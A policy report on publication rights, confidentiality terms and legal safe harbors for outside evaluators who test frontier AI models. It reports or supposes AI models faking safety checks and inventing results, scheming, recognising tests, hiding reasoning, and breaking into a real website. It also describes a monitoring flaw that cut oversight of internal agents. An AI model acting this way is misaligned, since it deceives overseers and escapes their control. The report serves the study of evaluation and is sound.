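OpenAI calls its published excerpts illustrative, so individual agreements may differ. Two of the excerpts (the supplier terms) use the word "Supplier" for the tester and appear to belong to the same kind of contract. Another (the researcher terms) uses "Researcher" and is a more permissive alternative.

The supplier terms let testers use their own work for research, academic, scientific and educational purposes. In some contracts the tester keeps this right, while in others OpenAI "licenses back" the work, which implies that OpenAI owns it. Testers must meet three conditions:

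- Their use of the work must not be commercial.
- They must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission.
- They must submit the work to OpenAI and get its written approval before "any publication or disclosure".

The approval condition applies even to drafts that contain nothing confidential. OpenAI gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons for review, but the published wording does not limit review to those grounds. The wording also sets no deadline for OpenAI to respond and provides no appeal.

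OpenAI's definition of confidential information covers its non-public models, their outputs, and anything the tester creates or discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. The definition also applies to individual versions and snapshots, so results from one checkpoint remain confidential even if OpenAI has released another. Evaluators can learn the most about a model's dangerous abilities from a version without safeguards, but OpenAI may never release that version, so those findings can stay confidential the longest.

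A broader definition adds nearly everything OpenAI tells the tester about its business and technology, all of the tester's work product, and the terms of the agreement itself. The tester must keep all this "in strict confidence". The agreement exempts information that becomes public through no fault of the tester, that the tester already had, or that comes from someone entitled to share it. Testers can presumably quote the excerpts because OpenAI published them, but a tester who confirmed that its own contract contained the same wording could still be disclosing a confidential term. OpenAI can waive this rule, and METR has openly described the company's power to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

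The researcher terms end confidentiality two years after information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers may publish noncommercial work without approval if their results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available, but they need written approval to publish results from any other version. They may also make disclosures required by law or a court, but must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

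The two-year limit may achieve less than it appears to. OpenAI could argue that a result from an unreleased checkpoint reveals a trade secret, such as how it trains its models, and the excerpt doesn't specify who would settle the dispute. The researcher terms also lift confidentiality "without granting any right or license". If another part of the contract gave OpenAI ownership of the work, the researcher might still need the company's permission to publish.

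### A finding ten days before launch

Suppose OpenAI gives an evaluator a checkpoint on March 1, 2027. On March 10 the evaluator finds that the model sometimes skips a safety check, claims to have run it, and invents the results. OpenAI launches a different version on March 20.

Before the launch, the evaluator can tell OpenAI privately but can't publish without written approval under either set of terms. Nothing in the excerpts makes OpenAI delay the launch, answer the evaluator or mention the finding in its system card. After the launch, the position depends on the contract and on which version the evaluator wants to write about:

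| What the evaluator wants to publish | Supplier terms | Researcher terms |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in the March 10 checkpoint | Only with written approval, with no end date | With written approval, or from about March 2029 if no trade secret is involved |
| New tests of the launched version | With written approval | From March 20, in noncommercial research |
| A comparison of the two versions | Only with written approval, with no end date | With written approval, or from about March 2029 if no trade secret is involved |

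If the March 10 checkpoint itself had shipped, the researcher terms would apparently have let the evaluator publish its result on March 20. Under the supplier terms, the evaluator would still have needed written approval, even though the model would no longer have counted as non-public.

The evaluator could try to avoid the contract by testing the launched version as an ordinary customer. Under the supplier terms, whether this works might depend on how the rest of the agreement defines the tester's work. If the new test fell outside the contract and the launched model still invented results, the evaluator could report the behavior. But it would still need approval to say that it had found the same problem before launch and warned OpenAI. Without that approval, readers would not learn that the company had known about the problem.

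If the behavior had disappeared, the evaluator could publish only a good result about the launched version, but the earlier finding would still be useful to other researchers. OpenAI might have removed the cause of the deception, or it might have trained the model to deceive only when it was less likely to be caught. Comparing the two versions could help show which had happened, but the contract restricts that comparison.

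OpenAI could reasonably reply that the faulty checkpoint never reached the public, and that an alarming report about it on launch day could mislead customers about the product they were using. The company might also have fixed the problem because of the evaluator's warning, in which case private testing would have worked as intended. These are good reasons to give OpenAI time to respond and to make the evaluator state clearly which version it tested, but they don't justify keeping the result secret after that, unless publishing it would expose a real trade secret or help attackers.

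### Industry practice and OpenAI's later principles

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published an account of how its member companies use outside assessors. The account divides the work into three kinds. *Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work, for example by repeating its tests, reviewing their design or examining the argument from the results to a claim of safety. In *robustness* assessments, outsiders apply their own methods or try to break the safeguards. *Supplementation* means lending expertise to the developer's staff, for instance by designing tests for the company's internal use.

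The case for approval is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. An expert hired to supplement a company's staff is close to an ordinary consultant, whose client would normally control the results. Confirmation exposes the assessor to confidential methods and data, so the developer has good reason to check the report for secrets. Robustness assessments are valuable mainly because they offer a second opinion, which is worth less if the developer can veto it. The Forum itself lists independence of judgment among the features of an effective assessment. OpenAI's stated policy of reviewing and approving publications does not distinguish among these kinds of work.

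The Forum advises developers to provide only the minimum information necessary and to protect training data and model weights. It says assessors should follow strict rules for handling data, keep to confidentiality agreements, and show that they can protect sensitive material before receiving any. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks, but an assessor who knows less about the model is more likely to make the mistakes that developers cite as a reason for review.

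The Forum wants assessors to document their methods clearly, report results comprehensively and be open about limitations. It does not say who should make the final decision on publication, and it lists rules for sharing findings while protecting proprietary information as work still to be done. The Forum describes current and emerging practice, on which its members often differ, and does not present its account as a standard.

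OpenAI set out its priorities and principles for outside assessment on September 22, 2026. Constantin reports that Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts, wrote the document. OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Each safety case must state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff met its conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. OpenAI also wants them to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks.

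The principles would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. A right to request redactions is weaker than the approval right in the 2025 excerpts if the assessor can refuse. OpenAI also wrote that access should let assessors "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards". That makes a veto over those conclusions harder to defend, but a public statement of principles does not by itself change a contract an assessor has already signed.

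On September 12, Altman promised outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that the company's announcement ten days later set no access terms. Altman's promise still counts against the claim that close access depends on developers having the right to approve what testers publish, because he offered both close access and publication rights. The protocols for OpenAI's first embedded assessments, announced in November, include a section on publication and disclosure periods.

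METR's accounts of individual projects allow a partial comparison for Anthropic and Google. Both companies could withdraw silently from METR's pilot study. The terms of METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed left METR free to share its main conclusions about risk, and were closer to a redaction right than to OpenAI's supplier terms. But they covered only that project and do not show what Anthropic requires of other evaluators. Anthropic has also said it will embed evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm it pays.

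### Accuracy and reputation

The main objection to an approval right is that readers can't tell whether a developer used it to correct an error or to protect its reputation. If an evaluator writes that a model "often" deceives users and the developer asks for "sometimes", the change may correct an exaggeration or soften an accurate finding, and the published sentence looks the same either way. If the developer refuses approval, readers see nothing, just as they would if the evaluator had found nothing worth reporting, and a confidentiality clause may prevent the evaluator from explaining. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

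OpenAI can point to its record in reply. It names three reports that it reviewed before publication: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5. Apollo found that o1 was capable of scheming, a result that a company would be unlikely to advertise. When outside reviewers recommended changes to the gpt-oss experiments, OpenAI published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the rest, so readers could judge the disagreements for themselves.

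This record shows that OpenAI does not block every unwelcome finding. But a list of approved reports can't show what the company refused to approve, or what evaluators left out because they expected a refusal. OpenAI also controls its own summaries of outside tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it wrote that it reports outside findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to judge what is relevant.

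Most of the developers' reasons justify something narrower than a right to approve publication. A right to redact can protect trade secrets, and a fixed delay can keep dangerous details from attackers while the developer works on a fix. To correct factual errors, an evaluator can show the developer a draft and publish any remaining disagreement alongside the report, as CERT/CC does with vendors' statements. Rules on isolation and monitoring can make dangerous tests safer. Only the wish to avoid surprises requires a veto over the whole report, and outsiders will find that wish especially hard to distinguish from concern for reputation.

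Developers could answer that somebody must make the final decision. An evaluator may reject a valid correction or fail to see that a detail is dangerous, and nobody can take back a secret once it is public. The developer usually knows the model best. This is a strong argument for letting it withhold specific technical details, at least until someone independent can review the decision, but a weak one for letting it choose how an evaluator words its conclusions, because the developer has the most to gain from a favorable report.

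OpenAI keeps more freedom for itself when it finds flaws in other companies' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* sets no strict timetable for publication and lets the company tell outside bodies or the public in some circumstances without the vendor's consent. The situations differ because a vendor's software is often already in use, and OpenAI may not have needed private access to examine it. Still, OpenAI accepts in this policy that a vendor's consent should not always decide whether others learn of a danger.

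An evaluator can describe in its report how the developer's review affected it. METR opened its account of the Hugging Face attack by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This gives readers a claim about the redactions from someone who saw the original evidence. Under the supplier terms, however, an evaluator would need OpenAI's approval to publish even that statement.

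## The case for legal protection of good-faith testers

OpenAI's right of approval applies to evaluators who have signed a testing agreement. Most people who test AI models do so after release and have agreed only to the standard terms of service. They don't need the developer's approval to publish, but the developer can close their accounts or sue them. Advocates of a safe harbor want developers' policies or the law to protect anyone who tests in good faith from both.

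The artist Reid Southen investigated whether the image generator Midjourney reproduces other people's work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Midjourney banned him twice after he first reported his results, and added a warning of legal action to its terms. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees.

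### The laws that testers may break

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. It allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. How it applies to jailbreaks is unsettled, because a person who jailbreaks a model usually has permission to use it, but not in that way.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they use a permitted part for a forbidden purpose. The ruling helps a researcher with a valid account who types a forbidden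 prompt. It may help less if the prompt extracts something the developer meant to hide, or if the researcher returns after a ban. The Court also left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether only a technical barrier can.

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the department's definition of good faith. The researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

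The policy only guides federal prosecutors, so a developer could still sue a tester. It also may not cover testers who show that a chatbot produces racist answers or dangerous medical advice, since neither is obviously a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty platform HackerOne, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

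Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software can be copyrighted, so the law can apply to someone who bypasses a login system to examine a program. Section 1201 allows private lawsuits, and a willful violation for profit can be a crime. Every three years the Copyright Office recommends temporary exemptions, which the Librarian of Congress may adopt. Security researchers have one, but it covers only devices they lawfully acquired or systems whose owner has authorized the research.

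In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service for popular systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in AI models, including jailbreaks. These terms are a contract, so a developer can sue a researcher who breaches them, but it can more easily close the researcher's account, often without explanation or appeal. The team knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities.

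### The clauses of a security safe harbor

A safe harbor is a public promise from the company that owns a system. Many software companies publish one, usually with the following parts.

- *Authorization.* The company declares that it considers good-faith research authorized. Liability for hacking depends on a lack of authorization, so this clause removes the basis for a claim. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, it may also help the company show that a tester's access was not a data breach it had to report under privacy law.
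- *Waiver of claims.* The company promises not to take legal action and sets aside any of its own terms that would forbid the research. Without the second promise, a researcher could have authorization under one policy and be in breach of another. IBM makes both promises, and also says it will not recommend legal action to anyone else.
- *Support if others sue.* If a third party brings a case, IBM will make it known that it had authorized the work. This gives the researcher useful evidence but doesn't stop the case. GitHub, which hosts software projects, warns researchers that it can't bind third parties and tells them to ask first if in doubt.
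- *Conditions of good faith.* IBM rules out attacks that overload a system, phishing, physical break-ins and tests that compromise or remove data. Researchers must normally report a flaw promptly and keep it private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

A promise of legal protection is much weaker if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. In 2024 both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. HackerOne recommends that neither the company nor the researcher decide alone, and that they look to common best practice if they disagree. It also says a company should not withdraw protection from research already done, or make protection depend on the researcher accepting new terms when reporting a flaw. HackerOne does not name anyone to settle a dispute, so a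 researcher might still have to persuade a court that they acted in good faith.

### The 2024 proposal for AI research

Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers, proposed extending these protections to AI in March 2024. They compared the policies of seven companies, and several of them summarized the results for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University. The main differences were:

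| Company | Protection for outside research, March 2024 | Gives users a reason for enforcement | Has an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, with the company as sole judge of good faith | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, with the company as sole judge of good faith | No | No |
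| Google | Bug bounty for security flaws | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Permits stress tests and adversarial attacks, but makes no explicit legal promise | No | No |
| Inflection | None found | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | No | Yes |

OpenAI had added the two categories of model research after reading a draft of the proposal, though their scope remained unclear. By then it had also shown that a developer might call research into its models hacking. In February 2024, when it asked a court to dismiss parts of a copyright suit by The New York Times, it alleged this about the newspaper's research into its model.

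The *legal safe harbor*, one of the proposal's two parts, uses the security clauses but extends them to research on any behavior that the company's usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or help with weapons. The company would also give up claims under section 1201. It could not waive criminal law, and generating some kinds of images is illegal in some places even for a tester, so the researchers asked governments to issue guidance or pass laws for such cases.

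The *technical safe harbor* protects the researcher's account, since a promise not to sue is little use to someone who can no longer log in. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it had closed by mistake. It would offer a transparent appeal and independent, timely review of research proposals, and would promise not to limit research because the results might hurt the company.

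Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to decide which researchers get access. Universities, nonprofits or a public body could approve researchers in advance. The developer would give each organization its own access keys, so it could trace misuse to the organization responsible. They think the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing resources with researchers, could run a pilot. A developer unwilling to share the decision could instead keep control of access but commit to an open appeals process, ideally with an independent reviewer.

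More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting legal protection for good-faith testers. The signatures are evidence of demand for protection, but they don't measure how much research fear had prevented. For that, the paper relies on informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. It describes researchers who chose less controversial subjects to avoid trouble, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. The authors acknowledge that their sample left out people whom the risk had deterred altogether, who would know most about its effect.

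*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) says that thousands of researchers without close connections to AI companies may be unwilling to risk testing models without legal protection. That seems plausible, especially for students and independent researchers who couldn't afford a lawyer, but nobody has measured the effect. A skeptic could point to the many published studies of jailbreaks, but the paper says much of this work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they assess.

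*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by many of the same researchers, proposed standard reports for AI flaws, broad developer disclosure programs that include a safe harbor, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Standard reports might reduce the confusion that the 2024 paper described. Researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to include the prompts they had used, and some companies were much more likely than others to answer. A shared system would help because a method for defeating one chatbot's safeguards may also work on its competitors, and a researcher who reports it to only one developer leaves the others exposed.

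### The Copyright Office's refusal

A 2023 petition asked the Copyright Office to exempt research on bias in generative AI from section 1201. Supporters later broadened the request to research on AI "trustworthiness". They included the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics, some of whom also wrote the safe harbor paper. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also endorsed an exemption.

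The office refused in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who led it as Register of Copyrights, concluded that section 1201 probably did not prohibit the research in the first place. She considered three barriers that researchers had described:

- *Accounts.* A banned researcher who opens a new account still logs in with valid credentials. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, does not circumvent a lock. Hacking the login system itself could.
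- *Rate limits.* These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who spaces out requests is staying within the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.
- *Safeguards.* Filters and safety training don't lock users out of a model, because it still answers a nearly endless variety of other prompts. A jailbreak prompt appears to pass through the same system as any other prompt, without disabling anything.

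Perlmutter thought the research was valuable and likely to be lawful under copyright. But the obstacles came from the companies' control of their own servers, which an exemption would not have changed. She quoted the safe harbor paper's statement that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. She also found no specific example of researchers abandoning a project because of section 1201. Southen's case did not help the exemption's supporters, since he had finished his work and Midjourney had not brought a claim under that section.

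The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because abandoned projects don't get published. Still, the office had reason to ask for examples. It doubted whether the law applied at all, which made an exemption based on general fear hard to justify. It also warned that granting an exemption might imply that all research outside the exemption's terms was illegal.

In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the office's reasoning because researchers could now cite an official statement that common techniques did not violate section 1201. The statement offers limited protection, however, because a court could read the law differently. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed with the office about new accounts and rate limits. But it thought that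 using a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its behavior, would circumvent a lock, so it supported an exemption.

Klyman and colleagues had pointed out before the decision that an exemption would also have left the anti-hacking law unchanged. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to extend the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act to researchers who study AI models through a developer's service. The bill would protect researchers who study social media, but probably not this group.

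The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next review and sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for good-faith security research should continue until October 2030. Anyone who asks again for an AI exemption will need to identify a researcher who gave up a particular project because of section 1201 and a technique that the section plausibly covers, both of which the 2024 request lacked.

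### What companies have offered since

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. Leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Some rewarded reports of security flaws, but few protected research on harmful model behavior. Several companies had told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government required it.

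On January 20, 2026, HackerOne tried to establish an industry standard by announcing its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and to draw out behavior its developer did not intend. A company that adopts it recognizes such research as authorized, promises not to sue, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports the researcher if someone else brings a claim. The company can then display a badge on its HackerOne page.

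HackerOne's AI safe harbor meets much of the 2024 request for legal protection but does less to protect researchers' accounts. An exemption from the terms should remove the usual reason for a ban, but the listed commitments don't include an appeal for researchers locked out by an automated system. Adopting the safe harbor also doesn't change a program's scope, so a company could display the badge and still exclude its newest model from testing. New HackerOne programs include the older safe harbor for ordinary software by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor.

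CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside research. Anthropic's disclosure policy accepts only testing done solely to identify a reportable vulnerability, and only the minimum needed to prove that it exists. That rule suits software flaws, which a single demonstration can establish, better than AI evaluation, where it may take thousands of attempts to find out how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Under its policy, researchers must also not reveal even the existence of a flaw without notice, so disputes are likely to be mainly about when they can publish.

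OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network from applicants, then commissions work from the members it chooses, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately to study safety and misuse. Both routes can permit work that the ordinary terms forbid, but only for researchers OpenAI chooses. Longpre and colleagues objected to this kind of arrangement because they thought connections to a company's staff improved an applicant's chances.

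Bug bounties for AI models are similarly selective. OpenAI's 2026 bounty offers invited researchers $25,000 for finding flaws in its biological safeguards, which gives specialists both permission and a reason to attempt difficult attacks. Inviting researchers also lets the company require confidentiality, as Zoom did in its private program. Secrecy is easy to defend for a prompt that extracts instructions for making a pathogen, but harder to justify for whether anyone won the prize, since disclosing that would tell the public something about the safeguards without helping an attacker.

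Governments can also run bounties. Congress had ordered the Defense Department to create one for AI models the military was adopting, but it covered only security flaws. Klyman and colleagues drafted an amendment to add "unsafe model behaviors".

### False claims of good faith

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor protects conduct, whoever the person is, so a criminal who asks a model for help with a cyberattack could not gain protection just by claiming to be testing it. They add that a court can examine afterwards whether the person reported the flaw, kept the details private and avoided harming anyone. Someone who used the model's answer to break into a hospital would not meet these conditions, and the company could still sue. Police could still prosecute in any case, since a company's promise does not cover crimes.

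Falsely claiming to be a good-faith tester gains a criminal very little under a legal safe harbor, because the promise not to sue applies only to people who kept the rules. Most people planning a serious crime would not rely on the developer's terms of service for protection anyway.

This argument works less well for the technical safe harbor, because closing an account can prevent harm that a later lawsuit can't undo. If a developer had to leave a suspicious account open while it investigated, an attacker might succeed in the meantime. That risk has grown since 2024 because models can now carry out cyberattacks as well as describe them. Klyman and colleagues' claim that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" is too strong, since tests by UK AISI and Irregular reached real systems in July 2026.

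The technical proposal can meet this objection if the developer may suspend an account first and review it quickly afterwards. An attacker would lose access at once, and an honest researcher would get the account back after losing some days of work. Approval in advance suits more dangerous tests, since an institution that vouches for a researcher risks its own access. But it would also exclude some of the unaffiliated researchers the proposal was meant to help, unless enough institutions were willing to sponsor strangers.

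### What a safe harbor does before release

Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal for models that the public can already use. A safe harbor promises not to punish someone for using access, and a person outside the developer has no access to an unreleased model. Its effect therefore depends on who is testing and which version they use:

| Situation | Effect of a legal and technical safe harbor |
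|---|---|
| A customer jailbreaks a released model | The developer will not sue, and must restore the account if it closes it by mistake |
| An outsider asks to test an unreleased model | None, because the developer can still refuse |
| A contracted evaluator wants to publish a result from an unreleased checkpoint | Probably none, because the testing agreement still applies |
| The same evaluator repeats the test on the released model as a customer | Protects the new test, unless the agreement also covers it |
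| A test accidentally damages another company's system | The developer may support the tester, but the other company can still sue |

The proposed waiver does so little for contracted evaluators because it would cover only restrictions in a developer's "Terms of Use and Usage Policies", not those in a separately negotiated confidentiality agreement. An evaluator who found that a checkpoint invented safety checks would be safe from an account ban for running the test, but the supplier terms would still require OpenAI's approval to publish the result.

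The accidents of July 2026 show that a safe harbor can also leave harm to third parties uncovered. An OpenAI model broke into a real website during Irregular's test, and the injured party was the website's owner. HackerOne's AI safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so OpenAI could not have authorized the intrusion by adopting it. An evaluator who runs dangerous tests also needs insurance or an agreement about who pays for damage, which a safe harbor does not provide.

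A developer could extend the idea to its testing agreements by promising not to sue an evaluator over an honest mistake or cut off an evaluator for reporting an unwelcome result. This would make it safer for evaluators to be candid with the developer, but they would need separate rights to see internal information and to publish. The technical safe harbor's independent review of research proposals comes closer to granting access. If a developer applied it to unreleased models, an outside body could help choose the testers. The 2024 proposal does not include this, and developers that have been slow to protect research on their released products would probably resist it.

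Protecting people who test models after release can still indirectly improve pre-release testing. A developer that expects outsiders to examine its model on launch day has more reason to describe its earlier tests accurately. If the developer reports in its system card that evaluators found no universal jailbreak and a protected researcher finds one within a week, readers can ask how thorough the earlier test was. Post-release testers can't check behavior that appeared only in an earlier checkpoint, a version without safeguards, or a model that the developer uses only internally.

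## The evaluators' case for editorial control and employee-like access

Evaluators need the developer's help, and usually have to work on its premises, to study earlier checkpoints, internal models and the software that monitors them. During 2026 they set out the terms on which they think this work is worth doing. They want to decide the conclusions of their reports, tell readers the conditions they worked under, and see roughly what the developer's staff see.

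None of these demands would achieve much alone. An evaluator with full editorial control but narrow access can write freely only about the material the developer chose to show. One with wide access but no control over the report may learn of a danger and be barred from disclosing it. Evaluators also accept some redaction, so readers can't judge a report unless its authors are allowed to say how much was removed.

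Suppose a checkpoint skips safety checks and invents their results. An evaluator that can only query the model can measure how often this happens. Training records might show that the model earned rewards for the invented results. Later checkpoints could help show whether further training removed the behavior or taught the model to hide it. The evaluator needs editorial control to publish findings the developer dislikes.

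### What evaluators miss from outside

Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from a developer's own use of a model, often long before release. A model that works against its developer could, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs. Testing is also difficult because of evaluation awareness, where a model that recognizes a test may behave differently.

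*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, presents evidence for this view. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. Signs of scheming can also increase partway through training and then disappear because the model stops spelling out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. Someone who tests only the released version would not see these signs.

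METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 is a more concrete example. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, caused Anthropic's system to misclassify the activity of the company's internal agents, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been unlikely to notice the flaw. Anthropic could have built a copy of the system for outsiders to test remotely, but the testers would have had to trust that the copy matched software Anthropic's engineers kept changing.

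This evidence supports deep access for studying training, internal use and monitoring more strongly than it supports deep access for every test. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluating a model just before release typically requires only remote queries to the final checkpoint. A biosecurity group testing whether a model can help with laboratory work may need a version without safeguards, but it has little use for the company's internal messages.

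Working on site doesn't guarantee deep access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's offices, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The argument for editorial control follows from the secrecy that deep access requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. The company therefore wants evaluators to examine the private material and provide evidence and reasoned conclusions to the public. Where readers can't see the evidence, they have to rely on the evaluator's judgment. If the developer could change the conclusions,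 readers would no longer have an independent judgment to rely on.

### The September pledges and the Forum's letter

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. He presented outside evaluators as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Soon afterward, Altman promised employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signaled general support.

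The pledges left most of the terms open. On September 18 Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The same day, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter proposing such standards. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All signed in a personal capacity, but some work for organizations that would benefit from the proposed terms.

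The signatories set five conditions:

- *Independence.* Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and make no payment that depends on the findings.
- *Several viewpoints.* Each company embeds more than one evaluation organization, with expertise in different risks. It lets evaluators report where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
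- *Transparency.* Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, and can describe their access and the wider terms of the work. They can also speak promptly to the company's board without the company filtering what they say.
- *Protection from retaliation.* A company may not punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. They need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue after an unwelcome report.
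- *Access.* Evaluators get the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who assess comparable risks. They can talk candidly and one-on-one with relevant staff. The company may make exceptions to protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The transparency condition allows a company to redact a report only through a time-limited process, and only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI's 2025 supplier terms have no such limits. A developer that followed the letter could remove a working jailbreak or a customer's name, but not a finding just because it would embarrass the company or contradict one of its public statements.

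Intellectual property is the loosest of the five grounds, because a developer could argue that almost any detail of how it trains or tests a model is intellectual property. The word "critical" should exclude minor commercial interests, but the letter does not specify who decides which interests are critical. The time limit also appears to apply only to the redaction process, so a properly redacted passage could stay secret permanently. That limit would still matter, because without it a company could delay a report until the model it described was obsolete.

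The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The signatories cite it as an example of how to turn such conditions into standard terms. They point to early adoption in a mental health evaluation by Transluce, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and SecureBio's own principles. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which should make that work easier to compare with other evaluations. But METR had let companies withdraw silently from the study behind its report, so an evaluator can apparently adopt the standard and still make such a concession. The signatories call for far more work on standards and enforcement.

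They also want developers to give independent researchers broader access and the public more information, whether or not evaluators work inside the company. Embedded evaluators are few, and each needs the developer's continuing cooperation.

### Testing a developer's safety claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer build each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, try to verify or disprove them, and report publicly on the results. Apollo drew many of its principles from auditing in other high-risk industries and considers them a minimum. It also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

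Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this approach to scheming models that try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It argues that a developer needs to be confident of four claims before it can safely continue:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
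3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning about it.

The claims make up for one another's weaknesses. A model might pass every test because it recognizes tests, so evaluators also look at how it behaved in ordinary work. A clean record there means little if the monitors would have missed an attempt at subversion, so evaluators test the monitors too. If training rewarded subversion, the developer has reason to distrust good results on the other claims.

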